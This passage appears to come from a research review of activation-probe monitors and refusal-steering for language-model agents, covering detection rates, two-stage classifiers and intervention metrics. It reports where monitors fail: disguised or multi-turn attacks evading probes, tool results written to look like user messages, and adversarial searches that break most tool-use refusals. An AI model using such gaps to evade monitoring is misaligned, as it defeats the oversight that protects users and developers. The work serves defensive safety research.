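| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A version of MultiMax with more components flagged 82% of the long benign inputs. The paper says that attention pooling raises too many false alarms on long inputs, but in its main results the ordinary attention probe raises none and misses most attacks. Training on long inputs worked well but cost 22 times as much, so the team selected the windowed probe. That probe also had to handle shifts other than length, and it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that a language model had disguised as stories.

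The system can pass uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues monitor only the text going into the model, so they have no results on reasoning or tool calls.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for monitoring Claude as it writes. A linear probe reads all of the model's layers at every token to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. During training, the probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens, which suppresses isolated spikes.

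Each label covers a whole exchange, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange is also labeled harmful. The team therefore weighted each token's loss by the exponential of its score. A token that scores 2 gets about 150 times the weight of one that scores −3, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. Agent runs have the same labeling problem, and the method could suit a run in which ten ordinary steps precede one harmful call.

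In a month of shadow deployment on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. In a two-stage design like this, a false alarm from the probe uses extra computing time instead of causing a refusal. But the design doesn't protect against probe scores that drift down, because the second classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe doesn't send to it. In the earlier example, a threshold that sends 5.5% of benign cases to the second classifier also sends 66% of harmful ones in chat, but only 27% in tool calls whose scores are 1 lower.

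In their main results, Cunningham and colleagues treat each exchange as a whole and give no separate figures for reasoning or tool calls. The evidence from production therefore doesn't show whether one threshold suits every segment of an agent's run, though it does support windowed scores and second-stage checks.

### The case for one probe

Both systems still use a single probe for everything they monitor, which is a sensible way to start. Using one probe instead of several mostly saves labelled data, threshold-setting and upkeep, since even several linear probes would need little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

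For requests that come from the user, a second probe may add almost nothing once the threshold is right. In half the models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, the conversation direction was the better one even with tools, and using both directions changed the AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with the better one alone.

Using separate probes also requires knowing each segment's type. The surrounding program can identify it from the special tokens, but an attacker can write a tool result in the style of a user's message. Because hidden states depend more on style than on these tokens, the correction for tool results might then be wrong.

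A reasonable approach is to start with one probe, correct its scores in each segment, and fit a second probe wherever there is enough labelled data to test one. The second probe is worth keeping if it catches clearly more at the same false-alarm rate on new tasks. A second probe for tool descriptions meets that standard in Syed and Yasaei's results, at least when measured by accuracy, but one for user requests with tools mostly doesn't in Rodríguez and colleagues' results.

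### What an intervention should report

Steering and patching results are hard to compare because "restoring refusal" can mean several things. Papers should state, among other things, which segment of the run they intervene on, since the steering by Yang, Meier and colleagues worked far better when the model could also rewrite its reasoning.

Token position matters both for computing a direction and for adding it. In Luikham's tests, the best position for steering wasn't the best for detection. Adding a direction throughout the run, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did, can't show at which point it affected the tool call.

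Then there is the outcome. A model can write a refusal and still call the tool, or skip the call and give a harmful answer from memory, as Mistral-7B often did in *Before Retrieval Begins*. A test that counts only refusals or only calls would score one of these as a success. The number of unsafe calls can also change in two ways:

$$P(\text{unsafe call})=P(\text{call})\times P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{call})$$

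Gupta and colleagues give both factors for harmful requests before and after ablating the chat direction.

| Model | Any call | Unsafe share of calls | Unsafe calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 59% → 37% | 78% → 64% | 46% → 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 14% → 23% | 89% → 78% | 12% → 18% |

The total number of unsafe calls doesn't show whether a model made more or fewer calls or whether the share that was unsafe changed. If only Qwen's call rate had changed, its unsafe calls would have fallen to 29%, so about three quarters of the drop comes from fewer calls. In Command-R, a smaller share of calls was unsafe after ablation, but the model made so many more calls that the number of unsafe ones rose by half.

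Even the unsafe share can mislead, because it also falls if the model stops calling tools on the worst requests. Comparing each request with and without the intervention shows whether an unsafe call became a safe call or no call. The difference matters most when a safe action exists. In the October logs run, for example, the agent could check the company's retention policy or copy the logs to an archive before deleting anything. A useful test would include such requests, along with benign ones that need the same tools, and would compare interventions that lose the same share of benign calls.

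Steering should also be compared with simple prompts, because its complexity is justified only if it prevents more harmful calls or does less damage to benign work. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, a safety warning, a more restrictive tool description or both lowered calls on harmful requests by an average of 14.2 percentage points in six models. With both in place, 6 to 72% of requests still led to a call. Gupta and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B on requests it had refused in chat, and a safety-minded system prompt reduced its unsafe calls from 37% to 11%.

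A developer can also have the surrounding program block a call when the probe's score is too high, leaving the hidden states unchanged. This suits the pattern Rodríguez and colleagues found, in which a probe can still detect harm but the model needs more of it before refusing. Unlike strong steering, blocking doesn't garble the model's text. It still produces false alarms, and the model might answer harmfully in words or try another tool, so the developer still needs to measure the same outcomes.

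Tests of resistance to attack also have to cover tools. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that models refused both in conversation and with tools, then automatically searched for small input changes that would break the refusals. Within 40 steps, the search broke 92% of Qwen3-32B's refusals with tools and 8% of its refusals in conversation. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 100% and 0%.
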